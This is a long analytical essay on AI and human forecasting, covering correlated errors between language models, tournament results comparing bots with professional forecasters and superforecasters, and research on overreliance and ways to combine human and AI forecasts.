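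Schneider and Schramm suggest that a copy's forecast offers no outside perspective because it repeats the same learned mistakes. This is plausible, but as Xu and colleagues point out, the experiment didn't measure whether the mixed groups' errors were more distinct. The mixed groups might have improved because their weaker members deferred to the stronger ones, which copies can't do. There may have been room for this kind of improvement, since Gemini did much worse than Claude when each worked with copies of itself, although the two answered different questions.

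The experiment also couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling facts. The background information, summaries of comments by Metaculus users, didn't reliably improve the models' forecasts even before they saw one another's answers, so models with different pieces of it had little of value to exchange. In other research that Xu and colleagues review, giving each AI system its own part of the evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving all of them the same evidence. This suggests assigning a team's analysts different sources to feed to their assistants, which may matter as much as assigning them different assistants.

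### Why different models make the same mistakes

Spiro suggests three causes of the similarity. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, refine them with similar methods based on human ratings, and build them on the same basic design, the transformer. The forecasting study didn't test any of these causes, but a much larger study of exam questions offers some evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, using more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on each. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

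This measure has an advantage over Spiro's, since two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers include wrong answers meant to tempt people, and students who get a question wrong would also favour those. Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher if two models came from the same company and about 8 points higher if they had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, because when the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and be marked as making the same mistake. But if the pattern is real, the leading models may become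 more alike as they improve. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has publicly described a connection.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of asking one chatbot to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest when the two models came from the same company or had the same architecture. An analyst who asks a second assistant to review the first one's forecast may likewise be reassured only because both assistants make the same mistake.

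Using models from different companies makes their errors somewhat less alike. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges checked labels for online shopping products. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

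There is less evidence on the effect of training with human ratings. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's own answers varied less after such training. Begin and colleagues, who measured the correlation of about 0.7 among copies of one model, also name training on preferences as a cause. Neither result shows that this training makes models from different companies more like one another. To separate the causes, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different text or with different ratings, then compare their mistakes.

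The best-known claim about similarity between models concerns writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, even across companies. In its main example, answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" reportedly fell into just two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that example and found that the answers didn't fall into two groups. It also found that the original comparison was too weak a test, because it compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Raw error correlations have a similar problem, since part of the similarity comes from the question itself.

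Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity after using a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also showed that changing the instructions reliably makes a model's answers more varied, a remedy the original paper had considered inadequate. Variety may be worth having for its own sake in metaphors, but a forecaster who rewords a question to get a wider range of probabilities may only be adding noise. The forecaster would have to check the forecasts against outcomes to know whether the new answers add any information.

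## What people still add to a strong AI forecast

AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a person could give a better second opinion than another model. That depends on whether people still know or notice things that the best AI forecasters miss, and AI forecasters have improved a great deal since most of the experiments described so far.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

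Metaculus runs a recurring tournament, now called FutureEval, in which AI bots and ten professional human forecasters answer the same questions. The spring 2026 questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. For the main comparison, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. It then combines the forecasts within each group, taking the median on yes/no questions.

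The scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead on a yes/no question means giving the true answer about 1.22 times as much probability, such as 61% instead of 50%.

| Tournament | Professionals' lead per question | Could chance easily explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | No |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | Possibly |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | No |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | No |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | Yes |

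Wilson published the newest result, from the summer, on December 1. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that they are equal. For the spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from a bot lead of 2.4 points to a professional lead of 4.9.

Individual professionals still tend to outscore individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four. In the spring the professionals averaged 22.6 points a question on the joint leaderboard, and no bot that answered at least 90 of the 99 questions averaged more than 20.5. Yet the two teams finished only 1.25 points apart, so the bots must have gained more from pooling their forecasts than the professionals did. One likely reason is that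 the ten bots, built by different people with different research methods, disagreed more than the ten professionals.

Pooling the bots' forecasts helped only up to a point. In the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the spring, accuracy began to fall once a team had more than ten bots and levelled off at around fifty bots, apparently because the additional bots were weaker.

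The other main scoreboard is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then evaluates their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

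The test behind this announcement measures how surprising the results would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these values is low enough to reject equal accuracy. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, but the Institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

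### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment disputed the announcement later that month in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in July 2024. AI developers can keep entering better systems while the human score stays fixed. The systems also answer newer questions than the superforecasters did, so the Institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. The Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

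One way around the problem is to give an AI the old questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question separately, a supervising agent looks up facts they disagree on, and a formula then moves the forecast away from 50% to correct for excessive caution. On ForecastBench's 498 questions from July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median and 0.145 for the public's.

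Because the researchers ran the system after many of the events had happened, it could have found answers online. They estimated that 1.65% of its search results revealed later information. As a harsh check, they took a simpler version of the system and replaced its forecast with 50% on every question with five or more suspected leaks. Its Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Leaks seem unlikely to explain the result, although the detector used in this check missed some of them.

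FutureEval avoids the problem by using new human forecasts in every tournament. Good Judgment cites FutureEval as evidence that professionals lead AI by a large margin, but the margin had narrowed to 1.25 points by the spring tournament.

Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters worked largely alone is harder to answer. In the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters averaged 0.14 in teams and 0.19 alone. ForecastBench takes the median forecast of several superforecasters, about eight per question in the data that Alur and colleagues used, which removes some of the noise in individual forecasts. But taking a median doesn't let forecasters share facts with each other, as a team discussion does.

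The company also objects to the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with the right database can make a good start on either. Good Judgment's clients ask about new kinds of political and technological risk, where data are scarce, and neither scoreboard tests this kind of work well. The company says AI has not matched its superforecasters on such work, but concedes that its sample is small.

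### Hardly anyone beats the market price

Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants each market question's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A system could therefore get a respectable score by repeating those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system, whose Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' median, which was 0.017 lower. Both differences look significant without that correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

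Dominus argues that testing the superforecasters and Cassi's system separately is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Institute named it for having done best on much of the same data, and the best of so many entries probably had some luck.

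Dominus describes the losing entries as worse than the price they were given, but the main test compares them with a newer price, from the day forecasts were due. The newer price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price on the same questions), so the test was harder than that description implies. The broad conclusion still holds, because 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than someone who submitted the older price unchanged.

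ForecastBench's own test runs show how much that market price helps ordinary models. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and higher is better, the models scored only 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models made the forecast worse by changing it. For a question with no market, the relevant measure is how a system performs without prices.

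The superforecasters had the same prices and used them. One wrote that a market's 36% seemed "about right". On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, their median scored 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. This suggests that skilled people can improve on a forecast that is already good, as they would need to do with a strong AI assistant. But the evidence comes from one round with few questions, and the confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.002 to 0.035.

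Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates. The AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and its written explanations showed that it relied on market data. In September 2025, superforecasters held their forecast of a Federal Reserve rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90% before moving closer to the others. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 compared with a forecast of 92%. If the Federal Reserve had held rates, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score.

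A better example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Futures prices shifted sharply to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market data can't avoid following such swings, but developers don't have to anchor it to that data. When Alur and colleagues withheld market prices from their system, it still scored 0.085 on 76 ForecastBench market questions, compared with 0.096 for the market.

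### Why parity changes the question

When AI forecasters were much less accurate than the crowd, the main danger was that people would move toward them and make the crowd forecast worse. Once the AI is as accurate as the crowd, that danger disappears on average, because moving halfway toward the AI improves the crowd's Brier score whenever the two disagree. If people copied the AI outright, the crowd would only match the AI's score and lose that improvement.

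Similarly, under FutureEval's logarithmic scoring, an average of two teams' probabilities can never score below the midpoint of their separate scores. In summer 2026, averaging the professionals' forecasts with the bots' would have lowered the professionals' score by at most 0.13 points a question, and the average would have outscored both teams if their forecasts differed enough.

However, equal average scores can hide large differences between questions. The important factor on any one question is who has more information. The table assumes that both forecasts make full use of what each side knows, that they typically differ by 20 percentage points (an average squared gap of 0.04), and that the unaided crowd scores 0.10.

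| Who knows more | Crowd ignores the AI | Crowd moves halfway | Crowd copies the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know everything the AI knows, and more | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Each knows something the other doesn't, and they are equally accurate | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| The AI knows everything people know, and more | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

People do best to copy the AI's forecast when it draws on all the information they have and more, because they have nothing to add. But when people have all the AI's information and more, any move toward its forecast adds error. A year's questions will include some of each kind. An AI could match the crowd overall by doing better on the many questions where all the evidence is public and worse on the few where somebody has spoken to the people involved. Forecasters can't tell from equal overall scores which questions are which.

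### Relying on an AI of uncertain quality

A forecaster usually doesn't know how much the AI knows. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be sure of gaining from its forecasts anyway. In their basic model, the truth on each question is a number θ, such as the size of an effect in an experiment. The forecaster and the AI each have an imperfect signal of it:

h = λ₁θ + human error

a = λ₂θ + AI error

The model scales h so that it is already the best forecast the person could make alone. She knows how accurate she is. She also knows how closely her forecasts follow the AI's, because she can easily ask an AI for hundreds of forecasts. She doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, because finding out requires outcomes, which can take years. She therefore considers a range of possibilities and wants a rule of the form h + b × a, with b greater than zero, that lowers her expected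 squared error in all of them.

If her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, such a rule exists as long as she is sure that the AI's forecasts have at least some positive relationship with the truth. If the errors go in the same direction, she needs more:

γ < δ × (1 − R²)

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the forecaster considers possible, γ is the highest possible covariance between the two errors, and R² is the share of the variation in the truth that her own forecasts explain. The right-hand side shrinks as her forecasts improve, so skilled forecasters have more trouble finding a rule that is certain to help them.

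The paper's equations also imply a simpler version of this condition, in which δ must be greater than the covariance between the AI's forecasts and her own. This means she must be sure that the AI's forecasts track the truth more closely than they track hers. Suppose the covariance between their forecasts is 0.45. She can safely give the AI's forecasts some weight if she is confident that their covariance with the truth is at least 0.5, but not if it might be only 0.4, because they may then mostly repeat what she already thinks, including her mistakes.

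This standard is demanding. A forecaster who believes an AI is probably good can expect to gain from it on average, even if she can imagine a case in which it would hurt. Byun and Wilder also prove that if she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, almost any additional information in them would be useful. A public track record narrows her uncertainty, which makes the standard easier to meet. Their result helps explain why people may struggle to use a good AI, but it doesn't show that the AI's forecasts are useless to them.

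### How similar are human and AI errors?

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two datasets. On 181 ForecastBench questions, the correlation between the errors of human experts and GPT-5 was 0.963. On 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and a smaller version of GPT-5 predicted effect sizes, it was 0.216. By their reasoning, the correlation on the ForecastBench questions is so high that people could gain almost nothing from the AI there.

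The ForecastBench figure should be treated with caution. Raw error correlations on yes/no questions are high partly because everyone's error includes the same outcome. More worryingly, the human forecasts in this analysis had a mean squared error of 0.514, more than twice the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On ForecastBench's July 2024 questions, the superforecasters' median scored about 0.11 and the public's 0.145. Individual experts do worse than a median, but not by enough to explain a score of 0.514.

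Another result adds to the doubt. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. That instruction shouldn't halve a competent forecaster's error. Both odd results would make sense if the data had outcomes reversed or matched to the wrong forecasts, though there may be another explanation. Until someone resolves this, the 0.963 is poor evidence about how alike people and AI are.

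The social-science figures look more plausible. The researchers tried several instructions meant to make the AI's errors less like people's, then used their cautious rule to combine its forecasts with the human ones. Human forecasts alone had a squared error of 0.00524 after a statistical adjustment.

| Instruction to the AI | AI's own error | Correlation with human errors | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
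| Ordinary forecast | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.0230 | 0.175 | 0.00520 |
| Forecast again with different reasoning | 0.0185 | 0.213 | 0.00519 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |

The AI's forecasts were least accurate under the contrarian instruction, but they improved the human forecasts the most. Combining the two with a formula reduced the human error by about 6%, compared with only 1% for the most accurate version of the AI. Contrarian forecasts are useful only in such a formula, and a person who relied on one directly would be misled. With 43 experiments, the differences between these gains could be due to chance.

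This was the only one of twelve combinations of instruction and task in which the error correlation changed from positive to negative. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may need to train models specifically to complement people, because instructions alone are unreliable. In the same data, statistically adjusting the human forecasts to correct people's systematic mistakes cut their error in half, from 0.0104 to 0.00524, a far larger improvement than adding the AI produced.

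### What happens when researchers combine the forecasts

The most direct way to measure what people add is to combine their forecasts with an AI's and score the result. Alur and colleagues did this on two sets of market questions, using the market price as the human forecast. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde did the same in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), using predictions about new products on the fundraising site Kickstarter.

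| Test | Human view alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Kickstarter projects (rank correlation, higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

The Kickstarter test used projects that had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money. Twenty models compared every possible pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. These predictions produced a complete ranking for each model. A group of 346 managers made the same kind of comparison, and three investors with business degrees ranked the projects without access to technology. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best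 investor.

Combining that investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a worse ranking than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which adding a person to a much better AI can bring back errors that the AI avoided. Equal weighting is crude when one ranking is so much better, but a different weighting would hardly have improved on Gemini alone. If we treat the rankings as ordinary scores, the three correlations imply that the investor's and Gemini's rankings correlated at about 0.58. The ideal mixture would then give the investor roughly 5% of the weight and leave the correlation with the results at 0.74. On this task, the best human judge seems to have had almost no useful information to add to the model's ranking.

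The design made that likely, because everyone saw the same standard summary of each project and so nobody could use private information. An investor who had met the founders or tried the product might have added more. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that people may be more useful for choosing questions and gathering information than for making the final judgment.

They also conclude that picking the single best model was better than averaging, but they identified that model after seeing the results. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' performance rankings correlated at only 0.54 with those in the first, so the best model in one sample may not be the best in another. Combining the two strongest models raised the correlation slightly, from 0.74 to 0.77, though chance could explain the increase.

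The managers' combined ranking was poor overall, with a correlation of 0.19, but it was better at identifying the most successful projects. The five projects it ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five and an average of 19% for five chosen at random. A crowd may still recognise a hit even if it is bad at ordering mediocre projects. However, one project raised more than a third of all the money, so this measure depends heavily on one or two choices.

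People had a better chance in the busy prediction markets, where traders had money at stake and could use anything they knew. The questions covered politics, economics and technology. The market was more accurate than the AI, but the best combination of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market price and one third on the AI, was more accurate than either. The three Brier scores and these weights imply that the AI's forecasts differed from the price by about 20 percentage points on a typical question. Evidently the market and the AI each had information, or at least made errors, that the other did not.

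The 1,610 questions came from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. The market price is also an imperfect measure of human knowledge, since some traders may use AI. The markets closed in the spring of 2025, so a current system would probably deserve more than a third of the weight.

On the ForecastBench questions, by contrast, adding the market price to the AI's forecast made it slightly worse. The AI's score of 0.075 matches that of the version that had already been given the price, so this step added the same information a second time. Including the price the first time did help, since the system scored a worse 0.085 without it.

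An AI could see the human forecast before making its own, or someone could average the two afterwards. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and other researchers tested which works better. They first compared twelve language models with 925 people in a three-month tournament of 31 yes/no questions. The models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from the human median. To keep the comparison fair, they recorded the human median on the same day as the models' forecasts, or a day later for new questions so that more people had time to answer.

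In a second study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* showed the human median to GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of the original human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the models' revised forecasts. The models evidently gave the human forecast too little weight. However, beating the revised machine forecasts is easier than beating the human crowd alone, and these models were much weaker than today's.

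The answer may be different for a stronger system. Seeing the market price improved the Bridgewater system's score on the ForecastBench questions from 0.085 to 0.075. Simply averaging its original forecasts with the price would have matched that improvement only if the two typically differed by about 25 percentage points, which is more than they did on the busy markets. If the gap on the ForecastBench questions was similar to the gap on the busy markets, the system used the human forecast better than a simple average would have.

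## Overreliance, and procedures that keep judgments independent

A formula can average a human forecast with an AI's, but a person who consults an assistant has to decide how much weight to give its answer. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a coalition will collapse at 30% and the chance of a rail strike at 60%, and her assistant answers 70% and 20%. If she stays at 30% and the coalition falls, she has rejected good advice (underreliance). If she drops to 20% and the strike goes ahead, she has accepted bad advice (overreliance). Telling her to trust the AI more would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. She has to get better at judging when the AI is right to reduce both.

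### Why people with AI often do worse than the AI

Researchers were studying these errors before most people had used a chatbot. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that did not generate text or images. The researchers expressed the results in standard deviations so that they could average across different scales. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance which of them is better.

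The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.19, but this gain could be due to chance because there were only 34 comparisons. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because the AI can fill in routine parts of creative work, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. Forecasting with an assistant usually resembles the decision tasks.

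Results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments in which people alone identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone managed 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. They suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it can't. If so, as AI forecasters improve, an assistant becomes more useful to most people, but they also get more chances to make a good forecast worse by overruling it.

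Chatbots have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature on generative AI, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 comparisons, while the researchers checked small samples. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The estimate of the shortfall comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Neither review measured whether people who used AI began to make the same mistakes as one another.

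### Copying, confirming and arguing

Averages can hide large differences between users. Vivienne Ming looked for such differences among forecasters in a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. She put 78 adults in Berkeley into teams of three and gave 14 of the 26 teams one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions drawn at random from a pool of 30, but each person entered their own forecast. The questions were live contracts on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and settled between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the model. She multiplied Brier scores by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

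| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| People who argued with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People who copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |

If these differences are real, how people use an assistant matters more than whether they have one. The 42 AI users averaged about 13.5, barely better than the 14.7 of people without AI, because nine very bad scores cancelled most of the gain. Those nine people would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Ming writes that the people who argued with the AI matched or exceeded the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's.

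The pilot is weak evidence. Two of the groups have nine people each, and because teammates discussed the same ten questions, nine people could represent as few as three independent discussions. Ming sorted people into styles after watching them work instead of assigning the styles, so good forecasters may simply be more likely to argue with the AI. The people who argued also scored about four standard deviations higher on intellectual humility and curiosity, an extraordinarily large gap for a personality measure.

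Some of the numbers are also odd. The weakest of the four models scored 7.1 alone, so people who copied their model should have scored about 7 or better, not 10.4. The confidence interval for people without AI implies that the standard deviation of their individual scores was only about 0.9 points. On ten yes/no questions, luck alone would normally spread people's scores by several points. Ming mentions the low variation but does not explain it. She also excluded one participant whose Brier score was negative, which is impossible. Xu and colleagues call the pilot preliminary, and Ming is preparing a larger replication.

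In a side experiment, Ming gave 30 other people an assistant that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Nine of them (30%) argued with it productively, and they scored 4.2. In the main study, nine of 42 (21%) argued productively, but the difference in shares could easily be chance. The people who would otherwise have copied the assistant's answers had none to copy and scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Such an assistant would stop a group from converging on one number, but most of its users would also lose the benefit of a good number. They also disliked it, rating their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

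### Replacing advice with a second person

The largest study of an alternative to AI advice is by Berger and colleagues. In their procedure, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person is called in only if they disagree. The researchers simulated this using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, some of whom had worked with AI advice and some without. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had answered without advice and worked out what the procedure would have decided. It was right more often than people with AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall and by between 0.2 and 6.6 points in the individual datasets.

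The reason lies in the cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up about 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up about 13%.

| Who decides after a disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 20% |
| A second person, who has not seen it | 71% | 53% |

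People with advice mostly kept their first answer. They rejected two thirds of the right answers they were offered, which is underreliance, although they also accepted a fifth of the wrong ones. *Do humans trust collaborative AI*, an undated account of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, describes something similar in forecasting, where participants used the statistical models less than one of the research teams had expected.

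The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, which gained about 15 percentage points over the first person's answers, and in 53% of the cases where it was wrong, which lost about 7, for a net gain of 8. Accepting the AI's answer every time would gain 21 points and lose 13, also a net gain of 8. On these averages, the procedure was about as accurate as the AI alone. It was more accurate than the AI where people were already strong, and it keeps a human in charge of every decision, which law or ethics may require. People who were given the AI's advice could have matched the procedure by accepting half of the correct opposing answers instead of a third, if they had still rejected 80% of the wrong ones.

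When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. The second person often made the AI's mistake independently. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was also right only 47% of the time, far below people's overall accuracy of roughly 69%. But the AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the procedure was still more accurate overall. If the other rates stayed the same, it would lose its advantage over advice with an AI that was right only about 53% of the time.

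The procedure also takes more work, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from this extra judgment rather than from independence. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for the disagreements. In a real office, people might also put less effort into a first answer if they knew a colleague would settle any dispute, and a simulation can't show whether they would.

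All the tasks involved classification. The closest to forecasting was predicting whether offenders would be rearrested within three years, but the analysis reduced those answers to yes or no. Two probabilities rarely match exactly, so a forecasting team would have to decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure with such a threshold.

### Assistants that argue

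In those ten datasets, the AI gave a label or a probability. A chat assistant can also give arguments for its answer, which may push people from underreliance toward overreliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people first answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to defend.

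When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had been right so far persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for assistants that had been wrong so far. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of bad advice didn't make people less likely to be persuaded. Conversation was also more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. People tended to get these questions wrong, which probably made them easier to persuade than an expert on a familiar subject. But forecasters usually don't get immediate feedback either. Someone who asks an assistant about an election next year won't find out for a year whether the advice was good.

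Bad advice can also remove useful caution. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and the share of "I don't know" responses by about 16. Higher stakes made no clear difference to either. A forecaster who doesn't know can stay close to the base rate. If a confident assistant persuades her to move away from it, her Brier score will be much worse whenever the assistant is wrong.

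When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way toward the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' estimates moved on average 51% of the way to the AI's, and apparently further under time pressure. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast outcomes for an imaginary city, see advice and then revise their forecasts. People who saw advice from a single AI gave it somewhat more than half the weight in their final forecasts. When people saw two AI recommendations, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight.

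If the average weight on advice is one half, everyone may have moved halfway to the AI's forecast, or half the people may have copied it while the others ignored it. In both cases, the crowd forecast ends up, on average, midway between the old crowd forecast and the AI's. But only a quarter of the original variance remains if everyone moves halfway, whereas at least half remains if half the people copy the AI and the others ignore it. Individuals are therefore more accurate on average when everyone moves halfway, because the crowd error is the same and the variance is smaller. A study that reports only the average weight on advice can't show how alike people's forecasts became.

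### Recording a forecast before seeing the AI's

The simplest safeguard is still to have forecasters write down a probability before opening the assistant, but this won't necessarily make them more resistant to bad advice. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments and in Liu and Sinchaisri's game recorded an answer first, so neither study compared them with people who hadn't. The record is useful mainly because it lets the organisation combine the two sets of forecasts by formula.

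The Auckland experiment by Lippert and colleagues allows a rough comparison between averaging forecasts with a formula and revising them with a chatbot. The students' crowd forecast had a squared error of 0.13 before they used the chatbot and 0.08 after 25 minutes of revising with it. The average of GPT-4's own answers had an error of 0.03. A plain average of the students' initial forecast and GPT-4's would have had an error of at most 0.08, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. So averaging would have reduced the error at least as much as the conversations did, up to rounding, and preserved the spread of the students' original forecasts. It might have done less well if GPT-4's instructions had come from people who did not already know the results.

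Recording a forecast before consulting the assistant takes perhaps a minute per question if analysts already have a view, and much longer if they have to research the question without help. Their first forecasts will also lack facts that the assistant would have found. An organisation could let the assistant supply facts while hiding its probability, but then all the analysts would get their facts from the same source. It also can't easily check whether an analyst asked a chatbot on her phone before recording her "unaided" forecast. The formula for combining human and AI forecasts is worth using only if someone tracks the accuracy of both and sets the weights accordingly. For one-off questions with no such record, equal weights are a reasonable start.

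People and machines can also trade in the same market, which combines their views without anyone giving advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), researchers and trained algorithms bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Markets with both kinds of trader generally matched or beat markets with algorithms alone, but did worse in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the results for any one field are weak evidence, whether good or bad. The algorithms were not language models. The human traders could see the price that the algorithms had helped to set, so their judgments were not independent. However, traders with private information had a reason to act on it rather than defer to the price.

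### Giving forecasters different evidence

Separate forecasts are of little use if everybody has read the same briefing, so an organisation might give analysts or their assistants different sources. In the coin game described earlier, a crowd that split the evidence beat one whose members all had the same half, but a crowd whose members all had the full evidence did best. Splitting the evidence therefore helps only when there is more of it than one person can absorb, or when the analysts later share what they have learned.

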